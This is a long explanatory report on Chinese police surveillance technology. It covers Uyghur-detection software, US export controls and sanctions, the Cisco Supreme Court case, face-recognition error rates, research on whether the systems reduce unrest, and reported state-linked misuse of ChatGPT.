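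IPVM then found a December 2022 Hikvision contract in the island province of Hainan that specified Uyghur detection. This counts as **ordered**. The contract does not show that anyone installed the function or that it worked, but it is hard to reconcile with Hikvision's assurance that its current products no longer had the function. According to The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023), the system ran on chips from the American company Nvidia, although US rules had restricted sales to Hikvision since October 2019. Nvidia replied that it had no control over the "downstream sale of its products". Hikvision did not reply to IPVM.

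Hikvision has also called reports that its cameras play a part in the Xinjiang crackdown "unsubstantiated", according to Axios' *Hikvision cameras help Xinjiang police ensnare Uyghurs* (2022). This is a separate issue from the ethnicity software, because police in Xinjiang can use the cameras without it.

### The "Uyghur alarm" test

Huawei sells computing systems for camera networks as well as phones and telecoms equipment. IPVM found a report on Huawei's European website, marked confidential and dated 8 January 2018, in which Huawei had checked whether Megvii's face recognition software would work with its servers, storage, network equipment and cameras. The report listed a "Uyghur alarm" among dozens of basic functions, and recorded that Megvii's software had passed tests of both the alarm and its ability to recognise "ethnicity" as a facial attribute.

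The right grade here is **tested**. Such a test is meant to check whether two companies' products work together, so a pass suggests that the alarm ran, but not that it picked out the right people.

Huawei deleted the report after IPVM asked about it. Huawei told IPVM that this was "simply a test and it has not seen real-world application", according to IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020). IPVM asked how Huawei could be sure. A week after publication, Huawei said it was investigating and did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group. Megvii said it did not design its products to "target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the report on the record. China's foreign ministry called IPVM's article "purely slander".

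Huawei's answer could be true of its own combination of products, but it does not establish what happened to Megvii's software on other companies' equipment. Megvii's denial is harder to accept because its software had a function with "Uyghur" in the name.

The best evidence that police have used such software is a New York Times investigation from April 2019. It reported that systems were picking out Uyghurs by appearance and keeping searchable records of their movements, and it named Megvii among the companies offering the technology. IPVM counted a dozen police departments deploying it, though much of its evidence consists of purchasing documents. At least eight police projects specified Intel and Nvidia chips for it, according to IPVM's *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent*. Intel condemned the use and said it had not known about it.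 These reports make it very likely that some police forces ran the software, but they give no reliable measure of its accuracy.

### What the Entity List blocks

On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The department said that they were implicated in repression, mass arbitrary detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities, in words that Hughes Hubbard (2019), a law firm, quotes. Twenty were government bodies: Xinjiang's regional public security bureau, 18 bureaus under it and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies:

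- Hikvision and Dahua, which make cameras
- Megvii, SenseTime and Yitu, which develop face recognition
- iFlytek, a speech recognition company
- Xiamen Meiya Pico, which makes tools for extracting data from phones and computers
- Yixin Science and Technology

Anyone sending a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence. The rules cover American products and some foreign ones that contain American parts or depend on American technology. For these 28 organisations, the requirement applied to everything under the rules, including ordinary items that most Chinese customers can buy without a licence.

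The listing does not freeze a company's assets or stop it from selling cameras in China or abroad, including to Chinese police. It also does not cover cameras built entirely from Chinese parts and technology.

The department later added other surveillance companies, including the face recognition developer CloudWalk in 2020 and the camera maker Tiandy in 2022. It added Uniview, another camera maker, in December 2024, after IPVM's *Uniview PRC China Investigation* described hundreds of the company's projects and its Uyghur-tracking software. Huawei had been on the list since May 2019, for reasons unrelated to Uyghurs.

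Separate US measures restrict what Americans can buy and own. A 2018 law bars federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua video equipment, and from contracting with companies that use it. In 2021 the US government barred Americans from investing in Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and others. The Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new Hikvision and Dahua models for the US market in November 2022. These measures reduce the companies' foreign sales and access to capital, but do not directly limit what they can supply to Chinese police.

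### Sales since the listings

*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a second study for C4ADS, uses government and corporate records to trace surveillance purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Kondi found that the listed manufacturers Hikvision and Uniview still made much of the equipment that public security bureaus bought. Much of the equipment reached the bureaus through Chinese distributors, especially the three big state telecoms companies. She concludes that sanctions on named manufacturers have less effect as China's own industry grows, and that governments should also target distributors and end users.

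Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion (roughly $13 billion) in 2024, although its annual profit stayed at around 12 billion. The company never depended much on American customers. According to a 2019 comment on IPVM's site, the US accounted for about 5% of its revenue and China for more than 70%. Megvii did worse and failed in its first attempt to sell shares to the public, but it is unclear how much of that was due to the sanctions. The sanctions clearly did not push Hikvision out of the police market, but nobody can say they had no effect without knowing how fast these companies would have grown otherwise.

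The effect on American suppliers seems to have been larger. The Associated Press (2025) found that the flow of US technology to China's surveillance system slowed considerably from 2019, after sanctions and public outrage, but that it had already given Chinese companies a base to build on. As late as 2022, Dell and its then subsidiary VMware still sold cloud software and storage to police in Xinjiang and Tibet, and to organisations supplying those police with data, according to the Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*. The biotechnology company Thermo Fisher marketed DNA kits to Chinese police as designed for the Chinese population, including Uyghurs and Tibetans, until reporters contacted it in August 2025.

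IBM said that it ended its relationship with Landasoft, a former reseller that built police software for Xinjiang, in 2014 and has banned sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. It also said it had no record of selling its i2 analysis program to Xinjiang's public security bureau. Nvidia announced in 2022 that the Chinese surveillance companies Watrix and GEOAI used its chips, partly to identify people by how they walk. According to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's investigation*, Nvidia told reporters that those relationships had ended and that it does not work with police in China, but it did not address its past work with a police research institute.

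American products can reach the police even when their makers have no direct relationship with them. In 2022, Haver's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* traced purchases through Chinese procurement records. Radio Free Asia's *China buys up US technology to keep tabs on its citizens* reported that police were buying American technology legally at trade exhibitions, from agents and distributors, and from US companies' subsidiaries in China.

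### Chips too weak to control

Another gap is that the United States restricts AI chips only above a certain performance level. The Xinjiang vocational school that bought 15 face recognition terminals in October 2024 signed a contract worth 796,900 yuan ($113,000), which specified Hikvision terminals that could each store 50,000 faces. For the computers that ran the attendance system, the contract allowed either an Nvidia RTX 4060 or an AMD RX 7600, graphics cards made for video games. *Hardwired Repression* (C4ADS, 2026) points out that both cards were below the restricted level.

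The US government set that level to keep China from getting the most powerful AI hardware. Matching a student's face at a cafeteria door takes far less computing, and a limit low enough to cover these cards would also cover ordinary gaming computers across China. Restrictions on particular buyers are more promising, because an Entity List entry can cover even a cheap graphics card. C4ADS recommends requiring checks on where exports end up and listing China Telecom and its provincial subsidiaries, one of which runs at least four data centres in Xinjiang. It presents the school as one example and warns against generalising from it. A specification in a contract doesn't prove that an American company knew of the sale.

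Restricted AI chips still reach China. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) counted at least 56 of them, worth about $1.7 million, in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and January 2026. That is a small number, but it covers only the contracts C4ADS reviewed. The buyers were not police forces.

### The suspended rule on subsidiaries

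An Entity List entry applies to the organisation it names. A subsidiary is a separate legal entity, so an exporter may be able to sell to it without the licence needed to sell to its parent. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with a rule that extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones, which would have covered such a subsidiary of Hikvision without a separate entry.

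The rule was in force for about six weeks. The bureau suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension to 10 January 2027, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce too. So as of early December 2026, unlisted subsidiaries of listed surveillance companies remain outside the automatic restrictions.

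### The Falun Gong suit against Cisco

Victims of surveillance have also taken American suppliers to court. In 2011 members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, sued the US networking company Cisco. They alleged that the company had developed technology for the police ministry's Golden Shield project that helped the authorities find, detain and torture them. Cisco had said in a 2008 presentation that its products could identify over 90% of Falun Gong material on the web, according to *Supreme Court kills suit claiming Cisco's technology helped China persecute Falun Gong* (Sherman, 2026).

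The US Supreme Court ruled for Cisco in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* on 23 June 2026. Most of the claims relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US federal courts over violations of international law. In 2004 the court had left open a narrow possibility that judges could recognise new kinds of claim under the statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, ended that possibility. She argued that only Congress can create such a right to sue, partly because these cases affect foreign policy. The court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not cover people who merely aid torture.

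The justices did not decide whether Cisco had helped China persecute anyone. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the decision shut out "virtually every future litigant" with a claim under the 1789 law. David Scheffer, a former US war crimes ambassador who had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs, criticised the ruling in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). The 1991 act allows victims to sue their torturers but not a company that sold the torturers equipment, though Congress could still pass a law that makes suppliers liable.

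## How well the systems work

Accurate face recognition is of little use to the police if the records they need are in another agency's database or nobody is free to answer the alerts. The software's accuracy therefore has to be judged separately from whether agencies can combine their data, whether police can act on alerts, and whether crime or protest falls as a result. The evidence is strongest on the software's accuracy and weakest on its effect on crime.

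### Chinese algorithms in American tests

SenseTime and CloudWalk make some of the world's most accurate face recognition software, and the US government still tests it even though both companies are on the Entity List. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs developers' algorithms on photographs that it withholds from them. In its 2023 identification test, CloudWalk led four categories, including one for mugshots in profile, and SenseTime led two, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. SenseTime was still among the leaders in July 2024. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that one leading algorithm, from the Japanese company NEC, missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, at a threshold that gave one false alarm per 1,000 searches.

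Chinese developers may have lost some ground in identification since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French competitor, announced in August that it led most of NIST's identification scenarios, including a search among 12 million people. For face verification, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* still listed CloudWalk among the most accurate in March 2026.

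NIST mostly tests face recognition on much better pictures than a street camera takes. *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes one set as similar to visa photographs, taken under staff supervision in good lighting, with nobody wearing glasses. People walking past a street camera often look down at their phones, wear masks or turn away.

In his talk *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of NIST said the software works within a "capture envelope", a set of limits on conditions such as blur, lighting and head angle. The best algorithms now tolerate wide variation in these conditions. Grother added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people, and algorithms found it from a photograph in which he had turned his head 90 degrees. With one of his harder pictures, only one algorithm, a Chinese one, found him, and it ranked him 15th.

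Poor images can also produce false matches. Grother showed a face image of 32 by 24 pixels that got a high match score against a different person. Turning the head raised the rates of both false matches and misses.

Error rates also vary between groups of people. In an example from NIST, one algorithm's false alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, partly because the database held over three times as many East Asian women. Chinese developers can tune their software on Chinese faces, so that ratio probably doesn't apply to their systems, but the example shows that a threshold chosen for one population can produce very different error rates in another. Chinese police do not seem to have published error rates for their street cameras, so any figure for accuracy on the street is a guess.

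### Why most alerts can be wrong

When cameras scan a whole city, even a small error rate can produce far more false alerts than correct ones. Suppose the cameras compare 10 million faces a day with a watchlist, and 200 of those faces belong to wanted people. If the software catches 90% of them, it correctly flags 180. If it also makes one false match per 1,000 scans, it produces about 10,000 false alerts. The table also shows how much time officers would need if each alert took five minutes to check.

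| False matches | Wanted people caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right | Checking time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 scans | 180 of 200 | About 10,000 | Under 2% | About 850 hours |
| 1 per million scans | 180 of 200 | About 10 | 95% | About 16 hours |
| 1 per million scans, with more misses | 120 of 200 | About 10 | 92% | About 11 hours |

The second row is too favorable to the system, because a stricter threshold also misses more wanted people. The third row uses an assumed detection rate of 60%, so 80 of them pass undetected. A dense network partly makes up for this because it has several chances to identify the same person, though a mask or an outdated stored photograph could cause every camera on the route to miss them.

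Longer watchlists make false matches more likely. If each comparison has a chance *f* of a false match and the watchlist holds *N* people, the chance of at least one false match per scan is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, or roughly *N* × *f* when that product is small. With 1,000 people on the watchlist, a false-match rate of one in a million per comparison gives about one false match per 1,000 scans (the first row of the table). As an example, NIST cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose cameras produced thousands of false matches, according to the US Federal Trade Commission.

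The same calculation gives worse results for an ethnicity alarm, because ethnicity classification is far less accurate than the best face identification. Suppose 1% of passers-by are Uyghur and the software is right 95% of the time for both Uyghurs and everyone else. Of 10,000 people, it flags 95 of the 100 Uyghurs and 495 of the other 9,900, so about 16% of its alarms are correct. If half the passers-by were Uyghur, 95% would be correct. The alarm is therefore least reliable in cities far from Xinjiang, where police have the most use for it. Police may tolerate the false alarms because they mainly harm the people who are stopped.

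Software that would overwhelm officers with live alerts can still be very useful to investigators searching for one face after a crime. A detective can look through, say, the eight most similar faces and reject the wrong ones, whereas an automatic alarm has to be accurate without this check.

### Joining the data

Chen and Greitens point out in *Information capacity and social order* (2022) that most research on the Chinese state's use of information had looked at how it collects data. Local officials, however, were buying platforms to fix "information islands", in which agencies hold data that other agencies can't readily use. This fits ChinaFile's verdict that coordination was partial at best. In *The party's AI* (2025), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, also considers integration at least as hard as collection.

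Local incentives probably explain part of the difficulty in getting agencies to share records. An agency that shares its records does the work and gives up some control, while much of the benefit goes to others. But officials gain from appearing advanced, and ASPI warns that both they and their suppliers have a motive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

The "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district, launched in 2018, is one of the best-known attempts to combine such data. It tracks 150 "vital signs", from emergency calls to waste disposal violations. Western media reported in 2021 that it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras, while a Shanghai outlet reported in 2019 that it shared over 8,000 video channels with the police. The figures are from different years and may count different things, but police may not be able to watch every camera that a city platform connects. In 2023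 Zhangjiang, a town in the district, sought software that would detect illegal parking and raise an alarm when crowds gathered. It also promised automatic enforcement, but ASPI could not establish from Chinese sources what that meant in practice.

Some integration has happened. An essay in the Journal of Democracy describes a portal that Guangdong set up in 2021 so that identity cards and household registers would be mutually recognized across the region that includes Hong Kong and Macao. According to the essay, the shared data helps the police.

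Police can also find people by combining data sources. ASPI reports that after the 2022 protests against Covid restrictions, police tracked down and warned even people who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers. Face recognition alone is unlikely to have identified them, so phone data probably helped.

### Informants and officers

After a system identifies someone, officers still have to find them. In 2020 a police ministry newspaper reported that Hangzhou's system had matched a man on the street to a known fugitive and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. This is good evidence that the whole process, from match to arrest, can work, but one case that the police chose to publicise is not evidence of how often it does.

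The political scientist Minxin Pei argues that people, more than technology, make Chinese surveillance effective, and *The Sentinel State* (Pei 2023) describes the system as above all labour-intensive. In an essay for China Leadership Monitor, he estimates from local yearbooks that ordinary informants make up 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. This estimate excludes the more specialised informants the police recruit.

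The formal agencies are small by comparison. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) reports about 2 million uniformed police and probably 100,000 domestic security agents. At the staffing ratio of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, China would have 8.4 million agents.

These headcount estimates suggest that the system isn't automated, but they don't measure how much an informant contributes compared with a camera. Pei's argument relies more on the kind of work involved. The authorities keep lists of "key individuals", and confirming where those people are often requires a visit or a neighbour's help. Even Xinjiang's IJOP, which ran largely on simple rules, relied on officials who had too many people to check on properly. Pei accepts that technology has greatly increased the Party's capacity, so the disagreement is about how much of the work technology can take over from people.

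### Face recognition and protest

Face recognition seems to replace some police labour. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local police forces that bought it hired fewer officers a year later, and that more of their new recruits went into desk jobs. The paper mainly examined whether the technology also reduced unrest.

They combined nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 with records of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, taken from a global database of news reports. Public security bodies had signed 28,023 of the contracts with face recognition companies.

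A simple comparison between places with more and less face recognition would mislead, because police buy more of it after unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police can't control. An algorithm selected combinations of weather conditions, and of weather with unrest elsewhere in China, that predicted unrest in a prefecture. The researchers then tested whether protest-friendly weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more face recognition. In simplified form, their model was:

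*Unrest = β₁ × AI + β₂ × Weather + β₃ × (Weather × AI) + controls*

The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread in the data. In a prefecture with an average amount of police face recognition, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-friendly weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations (β₂). With one more standard deviation of face recognition, that increase was 0.23 smaller (β₃), or about a quarter less. Where police had also bought cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras without face recognition had no clear effect.

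The one-quarter figure applies only to the effect of protest-friendly weather. In average weather, an extra unit of face recognition was associated with a fall in unrest of less than 0.01 units, which is close to zero. The baseline estimate of β₃ is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, though it is significant at the usual 5% level once the model accounts for population.

Although the weather may be close to random, police purchases of face recognition were not. A police force that buys the software may also recruit more informants or put more pressure on protest organisers at the same time, and the software would then get credit for the effect of those measures. The researchers ruled out some explanations of this kind. Face recognition bought by schools, hospitals and other non-police bodies had no clear effect, so the result doesn't seem to come from modern or well-run local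 government in general. Controlling for police hiring barely changed the result. However, the researchers did not control for the use of informants, which Pei thinks matters most.

Censorship could also distort the results if the places that buy more surveillance also keep more protests out of the news. The researchers answer that they found similar patterns for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, and that their counts closely match those from other sources such as Radio Free Asia. This makes censorship a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. The contracts also don't show how police used what they bought.

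*AI-tocracy* is the best available evidence that police face recognition, together with whatever else police do when they buy it, reduces some unrest. This conflicts with Pei's view less than it might seem to, because Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability comes mainly from AI. No comparable study of crime seems to exist, and while police can count the arrests cameras helped them make, they cannot count the crimes cameras prevented.

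### Deterrence through belief

Surveillance might deter people even if it works badly. Vivian Wang reported from a police technology conference for the New York Times in 2025, in *China's security state sells an AI dream*, and found it hard to tell how many of the advertised systems worked. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that accuracy matters less than pervasiveness, because people who believe they are being watched will think twice. If that is right, officials have good reason to exaggerate how well the systems work. In 2017 a People's Daily magazine told readers that Skynet's cameras left criminals "with nowhere to hide".

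The argument that people obey because they believe they are being watched is plausible but hard to test, since it predicts obedience whether or not the systems work. *AI-tocracy* found that adding cameras without face recognition did not reduce unrest, which counts against a simple version of the argument. Cameras are the part of the system that people can see, so if belief were enough, more cameras should have reduced unrest. Perhaps people already assumed that the state was watching them, in which case a few more cameras would have changed little.

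The 2022 protesters who covered their faces presumably believed the cameras could identify them, but they protested anyway. Police visits followed, and people's belief in surveillance probably fades without some real enforcement of this kind. That belief is also unlikely to stop an attacker who doesn't expect to escape. Violence on Chinese streets has increased in recent years, and in *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, Financial Times, 2026), Pei said the incidents exposed "the limits of China's current surveillance apparatus".

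### Language models and searchable video

In 2024 the public security minister, Wang Xiaohong, responded by telling police to upgrade their equipment and move towards predictive policing. The new products could spare police much of the work of watching video. Hikvision's latest systems let an operator find footage by typing a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat", whereas the previous system needed a picture to search with. Industry executives told Olcott that this already saves police in Hangzhou a lot of time. Their account suggests that police are really using the technology, but they work in the industry that sells it.

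Purchases so far look modest. The 12 tenders the Financial Times reviewed had budgets from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district, while analysts put the cost of the first generation of equipment at 300 billion yuan nationwide. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, set aside 900,000 yuan (about $132,000) for 175 cameras with software to detect abnormal behaviour. New cameras can cost up to three times as much as older ones, so some authorities keep the old ones and replace only the servers that process their video. Some have also paid late or not at all for existing contracts.

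Text search saves labour because it leaves officers with less footage to watch, but automatic alerts about behaviour could add work. Suppliers train the new systems to flag events such as crowds forming or a person lingering by a bridge, which might indicate a suicide attempt. Very few people who stop on bridges intend to jump, so most of these alerts could be false, as with the watchlist. A language model might discard the obvious mistakes before an officer sees them, but there is no public data on how many real emergencies it would also discard.

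Police forces have made many announcements about language models, but there is little evidence of results. Hangzhou said in February 2025 that its City Brain had added DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. The same month, police in Weiyuan county, Gansu, said their DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements to help deploy officers. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes police as still exploring such uses, along with report writing. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice gives a more concrete example from Yunnan, where police use DeepSeek to predict risks and move patrols accordingly. It forecast a higher risk of theft during major holidays, which an experienced officer could probably have predicted without it. ASPI judged in late 2025 that generative AI in these platforms was at a relatively early stage.

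The central government wants wider use of AI, but in an orderly way. In *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, translated by CSET, China's internet regulator encourages government offices to use language models for paperwork and surveillance. It also urges lower levels of government to use the same systems as those above them, which might prevent some new "information islands", or systems that don't share data.

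OpenAI can see what ChatGPT users type, so its reports are direct evidence of how some people linked to the Chinese state use a language model. Much of this use is office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a banned user, probably connected to a government entity, who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". Another wanted promotional material for a tool that would scan social media for political and religious content. The warning model was a plan, and OpenAI could not verify that any government body had used the scanning tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes accounts that used the vocabulary of China's public security system and asked for help with editing work reports and designing social media monitoring.

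A user linked to Chinese law enforcement also used ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns against critics at home and abroad, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI called the wider effort "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", which suggests that such work still required a lot of resources even with language models.
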